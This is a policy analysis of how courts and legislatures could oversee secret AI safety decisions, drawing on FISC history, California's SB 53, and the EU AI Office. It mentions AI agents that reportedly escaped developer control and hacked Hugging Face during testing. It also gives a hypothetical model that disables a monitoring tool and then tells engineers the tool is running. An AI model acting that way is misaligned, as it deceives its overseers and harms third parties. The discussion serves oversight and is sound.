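Another case suggests a different legal challenge. Agencies must publish many of their general rules without waiting for a request, and a community group accused the federal disaster agency of using "secret rules" to decide who gets aid. The Department of Justice reports that on 22 October an appeals court partly reversed a ruling for the government and sent the case back. The White House would reply that its framework is voluntary and so binds nobody.

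No ruling on the 30 records appears to be public as of early December. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has lost his job, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, could try to end much of the dispute by having the framework declassified and released.

### Britain's special advocates

In Britain, a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate can see secret evidence and argue for a party who is not allowed to see it. Parliament introduced this arrangement for immigration cases in 1997, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to civil cases in the higher courts. A judge can hear part of a case in a party's absence if open disclosure would damage national security and secrecy serves the fair and effective administration of justice. The advocate can talk freely to that party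 before reading the secret material but generally needs the court's permission afterwards.

Critics, including many special advocates, say that this makes it very hard to test the evidence. Lord Kerr said in a 2011 Supreme Court case that evidence nobody can challenge "may positively mislead". Suppose the government says in a closed hearing that a model wrote a working attack on a power grid. The developer might know at once that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards or used an old version, but the special advocate may not think to ask about either.

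Ministers replied that the alternatives were worse. The government had settled claims by former Guantánamo detainees, saying it could not defend itself without revealing secrets. Claimants can also lose when courts exclude evidence, as the widows did in Reynolds. The procedure at least puts the material before a judge and an opposing lawyer. In some cases about personal liberty, British courts have required the government to disclose enough of the allegations for the person to answer them. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the 2013 Act, recommended more support for special advocates. In AI cases, special advocates would also need a technical expert with security clearance.

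### If Congress lets the government block a model

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

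US senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would help a company in court, since the company itself would have supplied some of the evidence about its model.

The rest would need secrecy rules. The bill could copy the divided record from the statute in Anthropic's case, but a company would then know little about a decision that rested on a classified test. The company would also need an unclassified account of what the model did and under what conditions, and a cleared lawyer and expert to examine the classified material. A protective order could cover results from rival models. The record should include the testers' original report as well as the final version. The court should publish as much of its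 reasoning as it safely can so that other developers know what the law requires.

The speed of review matters as much as access to the evidence. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the June directive. A model can lose much of its commercial value during a year of litigation, so every delay hurts the company if it has to sue. But if the government needs a judge's approval first, a dangerous model might reach the public before the judge rules. Congress could allow an emergency block that expires after, say, two weeks unless a judge extends it.

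## What does the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court show about deciding cases in secret?

If Congress asked judges to decide in private whether a company may release an AI model, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) would be one long-running American precedent. Under a 1978 law, the court rules on government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. It works in secret and usually hears only from the government. Outsiders have learned how some of its decisions turned out through leaks, lawsuits and audits.

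### How the court works

Congress created the court after the Church Committee exposed decades of wiretapping without warrants. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or the agent of one. The court can approve surveillance of an American for up to 90 days at a time.

The Chief Justice picks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts. They serve for up to seven years and take turns on duty in Washington, a week at a time. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, described the court's routine in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government sends a draft application seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff telephones the Justice Department with questions and writes the judge an analysis that lists any weaknesses. The staff then tell the department whether the judge is inclined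 to approve the request, wants changes or plans a hearing. The government then files a final version or drops the request. If there is a hearing, a Justice Department lawyer attends with a witness from the agency. Nobody represents the target, who normally never learns of the case.

A separate Court of Review hears appeals. But the government is usually the only party and has no reason to appeal an order it asked for, so a mistaken approval usually stands.

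In 2008 Congress gave the court a different kind of work under Section 702 of the surveillance law, which covers foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court their rules for choosing targets and for handling any messages from Americans that the agencies collect along the way. The judge approves the rules but doesn't rule on individual targets, which is closer to a regulator's job than a judge's. There are hundreds of thousands of targets each year (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The court relies on the agencies to report their own breaches, which its rules require them to do immediately.

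### What a 99% approval rate leaves out

The court rejected only "a handful" of thousands of requests in its first 35 years, according to The Guardian's *Fisa court makes 'substantive changes' to surveillance requests, judge insists* (2013). Critics called it a rubber stamp. Walton replied that the approval rate usually cited, above 99%, counts only final applications. Suppose the government drafts 100 requests, drops three after hearing that the judge would refuse them, and rewrites 20 to satisfy her. If she approves the remaining 97, the official approval rate is 100%.

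Walton's staff had begun counting changes and found that, from July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. He thought those months were typical, but warned that it was often a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it.

His figure doesn't establish that the court was rigorous. Cutting an order from 90 days to 80 might count the same as demanding missing evidence of the target's innocence. A high rate could also mean that the government writes poor drafts. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the data was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court offered. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the letters could support the critics too, because they showed court staff meeting government lawyers as often as two or three times a week. Walton wrote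 that they met once or twice a month in quieter periods. The staff need those meetings to get answers because there is no opposing lawyer, but all the answers come from the government.

Walton also compared his court with the ordinary judges who approve criminal wiretaps. From 2008 to 2012, those judges refused five of 13,593 requests, an even lower rate than his court's. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a defendant can often challenge a criminal wiretap later, while the targets of foreign intelligence surveillance have hardly ever had that chance. We can learn more about the court from individual cases than from either refusal rate.

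### Everyone's phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. On 24 May 2006 the court used it to approve a programme under which phone companies gave the NSA records of Americans' calls every day. The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what was said. Officials argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered.

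Fourteen judges had renewed the telephone records programme 34 times by August 2013, according to the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013), but none had written an opinion explaining why it was legal. The first such opinion appeared that month, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders to the press. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) was the first official acknowledgement that no earlier opinion existed.

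The phone companies knew about the orders and could have contested them in the FISC, but according to Walton, no company that received an order for business records had ever done so. The orders affected their customers' privacy more than their own business. Only Yahoo had fought a surveillance directive in that court on its substance, in a 2007 dispute under a different law, and it lost.

Customers could not sue over surveillance without proof that it affected them, and in February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 for that reason. Snowden's leak gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) the proof it needed, because the order he disclosed covered its phone company.

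The trial judge in ACLU v. Clapper heard both sides and ruled for the government. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, unanimously reversed him on the meaning of the statute (Second Circuit, 2015). It called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). Officials had compared the phone programme to broad subpoenas in earlier cases, but the judges answered that every one of those subpoenas was limited by the facts of an investigation or by a time limit, and the programme had neither limit (ZwillGen, *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*). The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and it left the trial judge to reconsider an injunction (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015). Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 a few weeks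 later.

An opposing lawyer might not have stopped the programme in 2006. The trial judge in New York heard lawyers for both sides and still agreed with the government, as did two of the oversight board's five members. The appeals judges also had the board's report and two years of public debate, so we can't separate the effect of opposing argument from the effect of publicity. But an opposing lawyer would have made it harder for fourteen judges to go seven years without writing down their reasons.

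### What the FBI left out

The central issue in the phone programme was a question of law. In the Carter Page case, the court erred because it had the wrong facts.

Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the FBI was investigating whether the campaign had worked with Russia. The FBI obtained an order to watch him that October and renewed it three times. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. He told senators that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that there were 17 by the last renewal (Horowitz 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

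The applications relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports. The agents did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers, and all three renewals left it out. The applications also omitted that Page had for years told another American agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. One of that agency's employees considered him candid. Page could have told the court that he had reported these contacts if he had known about the case.

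Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled anyone, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the misstatements either. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, later pleaded guilty to altering an email so that it said Page was "not a source" for the other agency. In its *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said it had learned of the misstatements "in large part" through the inspector general. By then the Justice Department had conceded that at least the last two applications lacked probable cause.

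Horowitz then checked whether other applications had similar faults. Since 2001 the FBI's "Woods Procedures" have required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement they make to the court. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) compared 29 applications with their files. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications* reported on the Justice Department's own reviews of 2019 applications.

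| Who checked | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, March 2020 | 29 applications from fiscal years 2015 to 2019 | No original file for 4; apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all the other 25 |
| Justice Department and FBI, afterwards | The same 29 | 209 errors, 4 of them material |
| Inspector general, September 2021 | The same 29 | Another 209 statements without support in the file, though the FBI found it elsewhere |
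| FBI inventory | More than 7,000 applications, January 2015 to March 2020 | At least 183 files missing or incomplete, or under 3% |
| Justice Department, 2020 | 30 accuracy reviews | Material errors or omissions in 2 applications |

By March 2020 the auditors had found an average of about 20 issues per application, and about 65 in the worst one, according to TribLive. Officials told the court that many of the errors were typos or other small mistakes, according to a press report reproduced by the Department of Justice. By their count, fewer than 2% of the 209 errors mattered. But the department was assessing its own work, and the inspector general did not judge which errors were serious.

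None of these figures measures how often the FBI misleads the court. The auditors picked the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the results don't give a reliable rate for the other 7,000. They also checked only whether each statement had support, not whether agents had left out facts, so Page's applications might have looked much better on that test than they were.

### Misconduct the judges confronted

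The court's defenders can point to judges who punished or corrected the agencies. In 2000, after officials admitted errors in 75 terrorism applications, the court barred one FBI agent from appearing before it, and the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures to address the court's concerns. In 2009 Judge Walton learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. For several months he made the agency seek approval for its searches case by case. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under Section 702. He ruled part of the NSA's procedure unconstitutional, and the agency changed it.

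So the judges were willing to confront the agencies when they knew about a violation, but in all three episodes they learned of it from the government. The court has no investigators of its own, and it can't count on a reporting duty to learn of breaches that an agency has not noticed or does not want to admit.

The defenders are also right that one-sided hearings are normal for searches. A judge who signs an ordinary search warrant doesn't invite the suspect to object, and warning a suspected spy would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. Even a one-sided court makes officials put their case in writing, and Horowitz was later able to check what they had written. President Bush's wiretapping programme began in 2001 without officials making a written case to the court.

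### Outside lawyers and a publication deadline

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the court to keep a panel of at least five outside experts with access to secret material. The judges must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless they decide an appointment isn't appropriate. The expert can argue for privacy but does not represent the target of the surveillance. The act also requires the executive branch to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can.

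Bates had warned Congress in 2014 that an outside advocate would add little in most cases, because the advocate could not speak to the target or investigate the facts. He also feared that officials would tell the court less if a permanent opponent were listening. His first point fits the Page case well, since an outside lawyer with the same file would have known no more than the judge. It is much weaker for the phone records case, where the dispute was over the meaning of a word.

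Congress made further changes in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). The law requires officials to swear that applications about Americans are accurate, and it requires a court lawyer to write an analysis of each one. Party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees may now attend the court's hearings. The executive must finish reviewing an important ruling for publication within 180 days.

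The government has already missed the deadline once, according to Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reported that in March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. The court still approved another year of surveillance. The 180 days ended on 13 September, but the ruling was still secret. The senators asked for an explanation by 6 November, and for the names of the officials responsible.

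The unreleased ruling matters because the FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the court found more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, objects that this figure cannot include searches the agencies never logged. The objection is correct, but only the ruling could show how many unlogged searches there were, or whether the FBI made any.

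Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress extended it briefly and then failed to agree on a further extension. Surveillance continued because the law allows collection for as long as the court's annual approval lasts, and the March approval runs until 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply. The House had passed a renewal in April, with monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans' information, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up.

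The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would ordinarily help Congress judge such a dispute, as its 2014 report did. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving the board with one member when it needs three to act. In May 2025 Walton, now hearing ordinary cases, ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but the appeals court put his ruling on hold. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* probably makes the two members less likely to win. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), also an opinion piece, described the programme's overseers as "deliberately disabled" by June 2026.

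### A tribunal for AI models

An AI developer is far better placed than Carter Page was. It usually knows that the government is reviewing its model, and its engineers can spot a flawed test. It can also pay lawyers to contest a strained reading of the statute and appeal if it loses. A tribunal deciding whether to block a model therefore has little reason to copy the FISC's one-sided hearings. Its secrecy would protect the test and the model's dangerous outputs, which doesn't require hiding the case from the developer, even if some of the evidence stays classified.

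The FISC's experience is a better guide to cases in which the government and the developer agree. Suppose the Commerce Department asks a tribunal to approve a model that the White House wants released. The developer will not object, so neither side has a reason to argue that the model is dangerous. The public has no one representing it, as phone customers did not before the FISC. An outside advocate would be most useful here, and would face fewer of the obstacles that Bates described, since the tribunal could let the advocate question the testers and order new tests of the model.

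The tribunal would depend on the Commerce Department's testers for facts, much as the FISC depends on the FBI. Requiring a source for every statement in a submission would catch invented scores, but not a failed safety test that officials left out. The testers should have to swear that they have disclosed the results that count against their conclusion. Somebody should also compare a random sample of submissions with the raw test logs. The Commerce inspector general already has access to the department's own logs, though Horowitz's review suggests that the job can take a lot of work.

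Judges' interpretations of the law need to be handled separately from the confidential facts of a case. If a statute let the government block models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, the tribunal's interpretation of that word would decide what every developer could build. At the FISC, legal interpretations have stood for years before anyone outside saw them, and the executive has missed a deadline for publishing one. An AI tribunal could write its legal reasoning in a separate document with no test details and publish it on the day it rules, without waiting for the winning agency to release it.

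## Who checks the state offices that receive AI safety reports?

Most of the AI safety reports that American law requires go to state offices. Congressional committees and federal inspectors general have no general power over those offices, so the states have to check them. California's law has been in force longest, and it specifies fairly precisely what the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives and what it must tell others.

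### What reaches Cal OES

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send summaries of the risks from internal use, and only they face a penalty for failing to report, of at most $1 million per violation.

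Most of the incident definitions require harm that has already happened. The exception is a model's deception of its developer, which can count before anyone is hurt if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident.

Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. The attack injured nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage, which was a larger obstacle than the law's exclusion for evaluations. That exclusion probably explains less of the decision than it seems to, because it covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking.

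A later lawsuit by the state suggests how much this definition can miss. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the attorney general's complaint says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. The figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figure is right, a developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times in testing without owing Cal OES an incident report.

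The internal-use summaries could fill some of this gap, since they cover risks that have not yet caused harm. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and the statute does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer that learns more about an incident after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to.

The law's public-records exemption covers the reports but does not mention Cal OES's own records about them. A journalist could therefore ask how many reports the office has received or how quickly staff read them, although other exemptions might protect some of the answers.

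SB 53 gives legislators no right to see the reports. Cal OES or the attorney general may share incident and employee reports with them, but the law sets no deadline for deciding and does not require a reason for refusing. Having two officials with this discretion helps a little, because the attorney general is elected separately from the governor and might share a report that Cal OES would withhold.

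### The January report

The anonymised annual report is the only regular account that the Legislature will get from Cal OES. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

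Suppose that in 2027 a fictional developer, Larkspur, finds that one of its models has been deceiving its engineers. The second column shows what Cal OES might hold by the end of the year, and the third shows what the Legislature might read.

| Detail | Cal OES's files | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkspur, which has filed two similar reports that year | A frontier developer |
| Event | A model switched off a monitoring tool, then told engineers that the tool was running | Deception to subvert a developer's controls |
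| Setting | An unreleased model, writing software inside the company | Internal use |
| Timing | Discovered on 16 February, reported on 12 March | 2027 |
| State's response | Staff read the report on 2 April and asked no questions | Nothing |

The legislator learns that models have deceived a developer during internal use, which might justify a hearing. She does not learn that all three incidents happened at one company, that Larkspur missed the 3 March deadline by nine days and could owe a penalty, or that Cal OES took three weeks to read a warning and then did nothing about it.

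Removing Larkspur's name hides the company, as anonymisation is meant to do, but most of the information missing from the last two rows is about Cal OES. The office could publish the number of late filings and its average time to review them without identifying anyone, though SB 53 neither requires nor forbids this. The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it need not mention a backlog of unread filings.

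The problem is worse because few companies train models large enough for the law to cover. Even a vague description of a single incident might identify its source, which would give Cal OES a reason to make the description vaguer still. The report does not cover the internal-use summaries.

If the first report lists no incidents, that would not be evidence that little went wrong in 2026, because it would be compatible with every loss of control described in the attorney general's complaint. Legislators will be able to compare it only with the annual report that the attorney general must also start publishing, on the complaints he receives from developers' employees. If there are several complaints and no incidents, legislators would have good reason to ask Cal OES how it reads the definition.

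Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definition of "frontier model" and to which developers the law covers. The law does not require it to reconsider what counts as an incident, so this review will not fix that definition. The department invites public comments for the review on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page and asks people not to include confidential information.

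### Who could look behind it

After the August hearing at which Cal OES explained its decision on Hugging Face, lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts again in October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Legislative committees can also press for answers through the state budget, and can subpoena officials if their chamber authorises it. Democrats control both the Legislature and the governor's office, so the majority has less partisan reason to embarrass Cal OES than the new House majority has to embarrass the Commerce Department.

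The California State Auditor is probably best placed to examine the filings. The office does for the Legislature roughly what the GAO does for Congress. SB 53 gives it no role, but section 8545.2 of the state's Government Code lets it see state agencies' records for its audits. An auditor assigned to find out whether anyone reads the internal-use summaries would also have a strong claim to the "specific need to know" that SB 53 requires.

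Any legislator can ask the Joint Legislative Audit Committee to approve an audit. For an individual member, this is more promising than writing to Cal OES. The auditor could count late filings and unread reports, then publish the totals without naming the companies. An audit usually takes months, so one approved in early 2027 would finish too late to check the first annual report before legislators use it.

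(State employees can also report wrongdoing to the auditor in confidence. A Cal OES analyst whose manager told her to ignore a filing could therefore complain to someone outside the office.)

The attorney general has shown that he can get information that the filing system did not. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the start of October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the case relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. OpenAI says that it has cooperated and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

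The attorney general checks companies much more readily than he checks Cal OES. Only he can sue for SB 53's civil penalties for late or missing reports, so he has good reason to ask Cal OES whether reports arrived on time. But his office ordinarily represents state agencies in court, so accusing one of neglecting the reports it receives would be awkward.

Successive digests collected by CalMatters show that an earlier version of the bill would have had developers report incidents to the attorney general. From 2030, large developers would also have hired independent auditors, who would have sent him summaries of their findings. Legislators moved the incident reports to Cal OES and removed the audits. Moving the reports may have encouraged candour, since a company will have its lawyers word anything it sends to a prosecutor. Removing the audits deprived the state of a second account to compare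 with the developer's own.

Employees may be the people best able to tell an overseer what a company's filing omitted, but SB 53's new whistleblower protections are narrow. They cover people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and they protect disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. They don't cover disclosures to Cal OES or the Legislature, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who testify to a public body about a suspected breach of the law. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If that is true, employees may be afraid to report omissions.

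Courts play a small role in this oversight. California residents can ask a judge to order officials to perform a clear public duty, and the state's standing rules are looser than the federal ones. Someone could probably sue if Cal OES never produced its annual report. A judge would be much less willing to decide whether staff had reviewed a filing carefully enough, because SB 53 requires a review but doesn't say what it must involve.

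### Can an emergency office do this job?

California has inspectors general for a few subjects, such as prisons, but none for the executive branch as a whole, and SB 53 did not create one for Cal OES's AI work. The law also appropriated no money for that work, so the funds have to come from the state budget. Cal OES runs the reporting portal through its cybersecurity centre. The agency's page for people making reports does not list the centre's AI staffing or budget, or the number of reports received.

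There are good reasons to choose an emergency office. Cal OES already works with power companies, water systems and police forces, and it has to protect information that would help someone attack them. Its cybersecurity centre also shares threat information with other states. If a developer warned that a model had found a way into a hospital network, these officials would know whom to call, even at night. A new AI agency would need years to build those relationships.

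Judging a developer's account of its own model takes different skills from managing disasters, and AI is a small part of Cal OES's work. Of the 49 bills listed as analysed in its *End of Year Legislative Report 2025* (2025), three mention artificial intelligence in their titles, and many of the others concern wildfires, floods and other disasters. The list is only a rough guide to what staff know, and the office has been recruiting. Michael Chen, who helped to write the Carnegie report with Ziosi, now works there. Two other contributors to that report have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it supervises for the same few people.

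Both views may be right, because they are about different tasks. Cal OES's experience is a good reason to trust it to store filings and pass on urgent warnings, but it is little evidence that the office would notice if a risk summary left out the worst test result. The lack of scrutiny would be a problem even with excellent staff, because legislators currently cannot tell whether an office reads every filing closely or stores them unopened.

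### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day California's first annual report is due. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department is a regulator, unlike the emergency response agency California chose. It supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to reading companies' confidential accounts of their own risks with skepticism, but it will also have to learn about AI.

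Outside review looks somewhat stronger in New York and Illinois. New York's comptroller audits state agencies, and the state has an inspector general for the executive branch. Illinois has an auditor general and an inspector general for the agencies under its governor. Both inspectors general mostly investigate misconduct, so they would be more useful if an official leaked a filing or took a favour from a developer than if staff misunderstood what they read.

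Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party safety audits, a requirement that California dropped. An overseer who can see both the developer's filing and the auditor's findings can check what the state office reports about them. The audits will help much less if only that office receives them.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because of that overlap, legislators could easily check their own state's office by comparing its reports with those from other states. If New York's annual report describes four incidents and California's describes none, California legislators should ask why. The states may define incidents differently, but the California office would have to explain the difference.

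### More filings, or none

Cal OES may soon receive many more reports. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, including a requirement to report a wider range of losses of control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, released in November, proposes cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting contractors and former employees who raise concerns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign them.

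Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing this autumn. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November report proposes making such verification mandatory and having the verifiers give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then have an independent account of each large developer as well as the developer's own.

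That would help the State Auditor considerably. It would also give the state more secrets that the public must trust it to handle, and the proposals focus on checking companies. For example, state officials could order a dangerous model shut down, and a developer could challenge the order in court. Cal OES would investigate afterwards and identify the lessons. If Cal OES had ignored an earlier warning about the same model, it would be investigating its own mistake.

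Federal action could reduce what state offices learn from developers. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz promised in 2025 to revive his campaign to stop states from regulating AI. California's attorney general says he has opposed three such federal attempts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore excuse a developer from telling California about something that happened during the test.

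California could also stop receiving incident reports by its own choice. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require reports to the state. If the Super Intelligence Force's work leads to mandatory federal reporting, Cal OES could approve it as a substitute, and developers who opted in would report incidents only to the federal government. They would still have to send California the internal-use summaries. State legislators who wanted to know about an incident would have to ask a federal agency that they cannot subpoena or audit and whose budget they do not control.

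## Who checks the EU AI Office?

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California, but it notified the European Union under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Such reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published this report. Several EU bodies could ask what the Office did with it, but few can require the Office to show it to them.

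### What developers give the Office

Most of the sensitive material concerns models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

| What the Office receives | How it arrives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The developer keeps it and hands it over on request | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Serious-incident reports | The developer sends them without undue delay | AI Act, Article 55 |
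| Safety frameworks and model reports | Companies that signed the Code of Practice send them | Voluntary code |
| Answers to formal requests | The developer replies by a set deadline | AI Act, Article 91 |
| Access to the model itself | The developer provides it when the Commission demands it | AI Act, Article 92 |

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A signatory's safety framework explains how the company manages risk in general, and a model report gives the risk analysis and safeguards for one model. The framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risk, according to the European Commission's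 *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). An overseer could use that description to identify whom to question.

Until this summer, the Office could test a frontier model only if the company offered it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI volunteered access to a cybersecurity model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no offer. The Commission can now demand access. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires each demand to state its purpose and reasons, so a later overseer will at least have a document to examine.

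The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights and source code. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logs of what they do with the model, which keeps the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. But if an auditor later suspected that evaluators had mishandled the model, the auditor would have no company log to compare with the Commission's own.

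### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the law, including the Commission, to keep what they learn confidential. Recital 167 lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it, so the Office may have lawfully deleted a file before an overseer asks to see it.

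Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours companies, because authorities may disclose information only when strictly necessary, while a company often needs only to assert that something is secret. This is partly wrong, because the Act uses strict necessity to limit what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission's 2026 regulation also lets officials require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, and treat the information as not confidential if the company does not. But the criticism is stronger for most filings, which will never become part of such proceedings.

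Article 78 does not mention the European Parliament, and the AI Act has no clause like the one in the US Freedom of Information Act that preserves Congress's access. The Commission could therefore argue that Article 78 limits what it may show members of Parliament. Parliament could reply that giving a document to a few people who must keep it secret does not breach confidentiality.

### A regulator inside the Commission

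The AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency. The department also funds AI research and promotes European AI, so it both promotes and regulates the technology, a combination that critics of the Atomic Energy Commission disliked. The European Commission as a whole decides on fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

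EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some protection. But the Commission also conducts the EU's trade talks with the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, and a large fine could complicate those talks. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had dropped a case because the evidence was weak or to avoid disrupting the talks.

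One advantage for oversight is that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answers to Parliament for the Office's work. Parliament can ask the Commission's president to withdraw confidence in her, and the president must then either require her to resign or explain the refusal to Parliament. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it is very unlikely to do that over a missing safety report.

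### What Parliament can ask for

Any member of Parliament can send the Commission written questions. Parliament publishes the answers, so members can use them to learn how many incident reports the Office has received, but not what the reports contain. Committees can also invite commissioners and officials to appear. Members of the internal market and civil liberties committees run a joint working group that monitors the AI Act, but the group has no right of its own to confidential documents.

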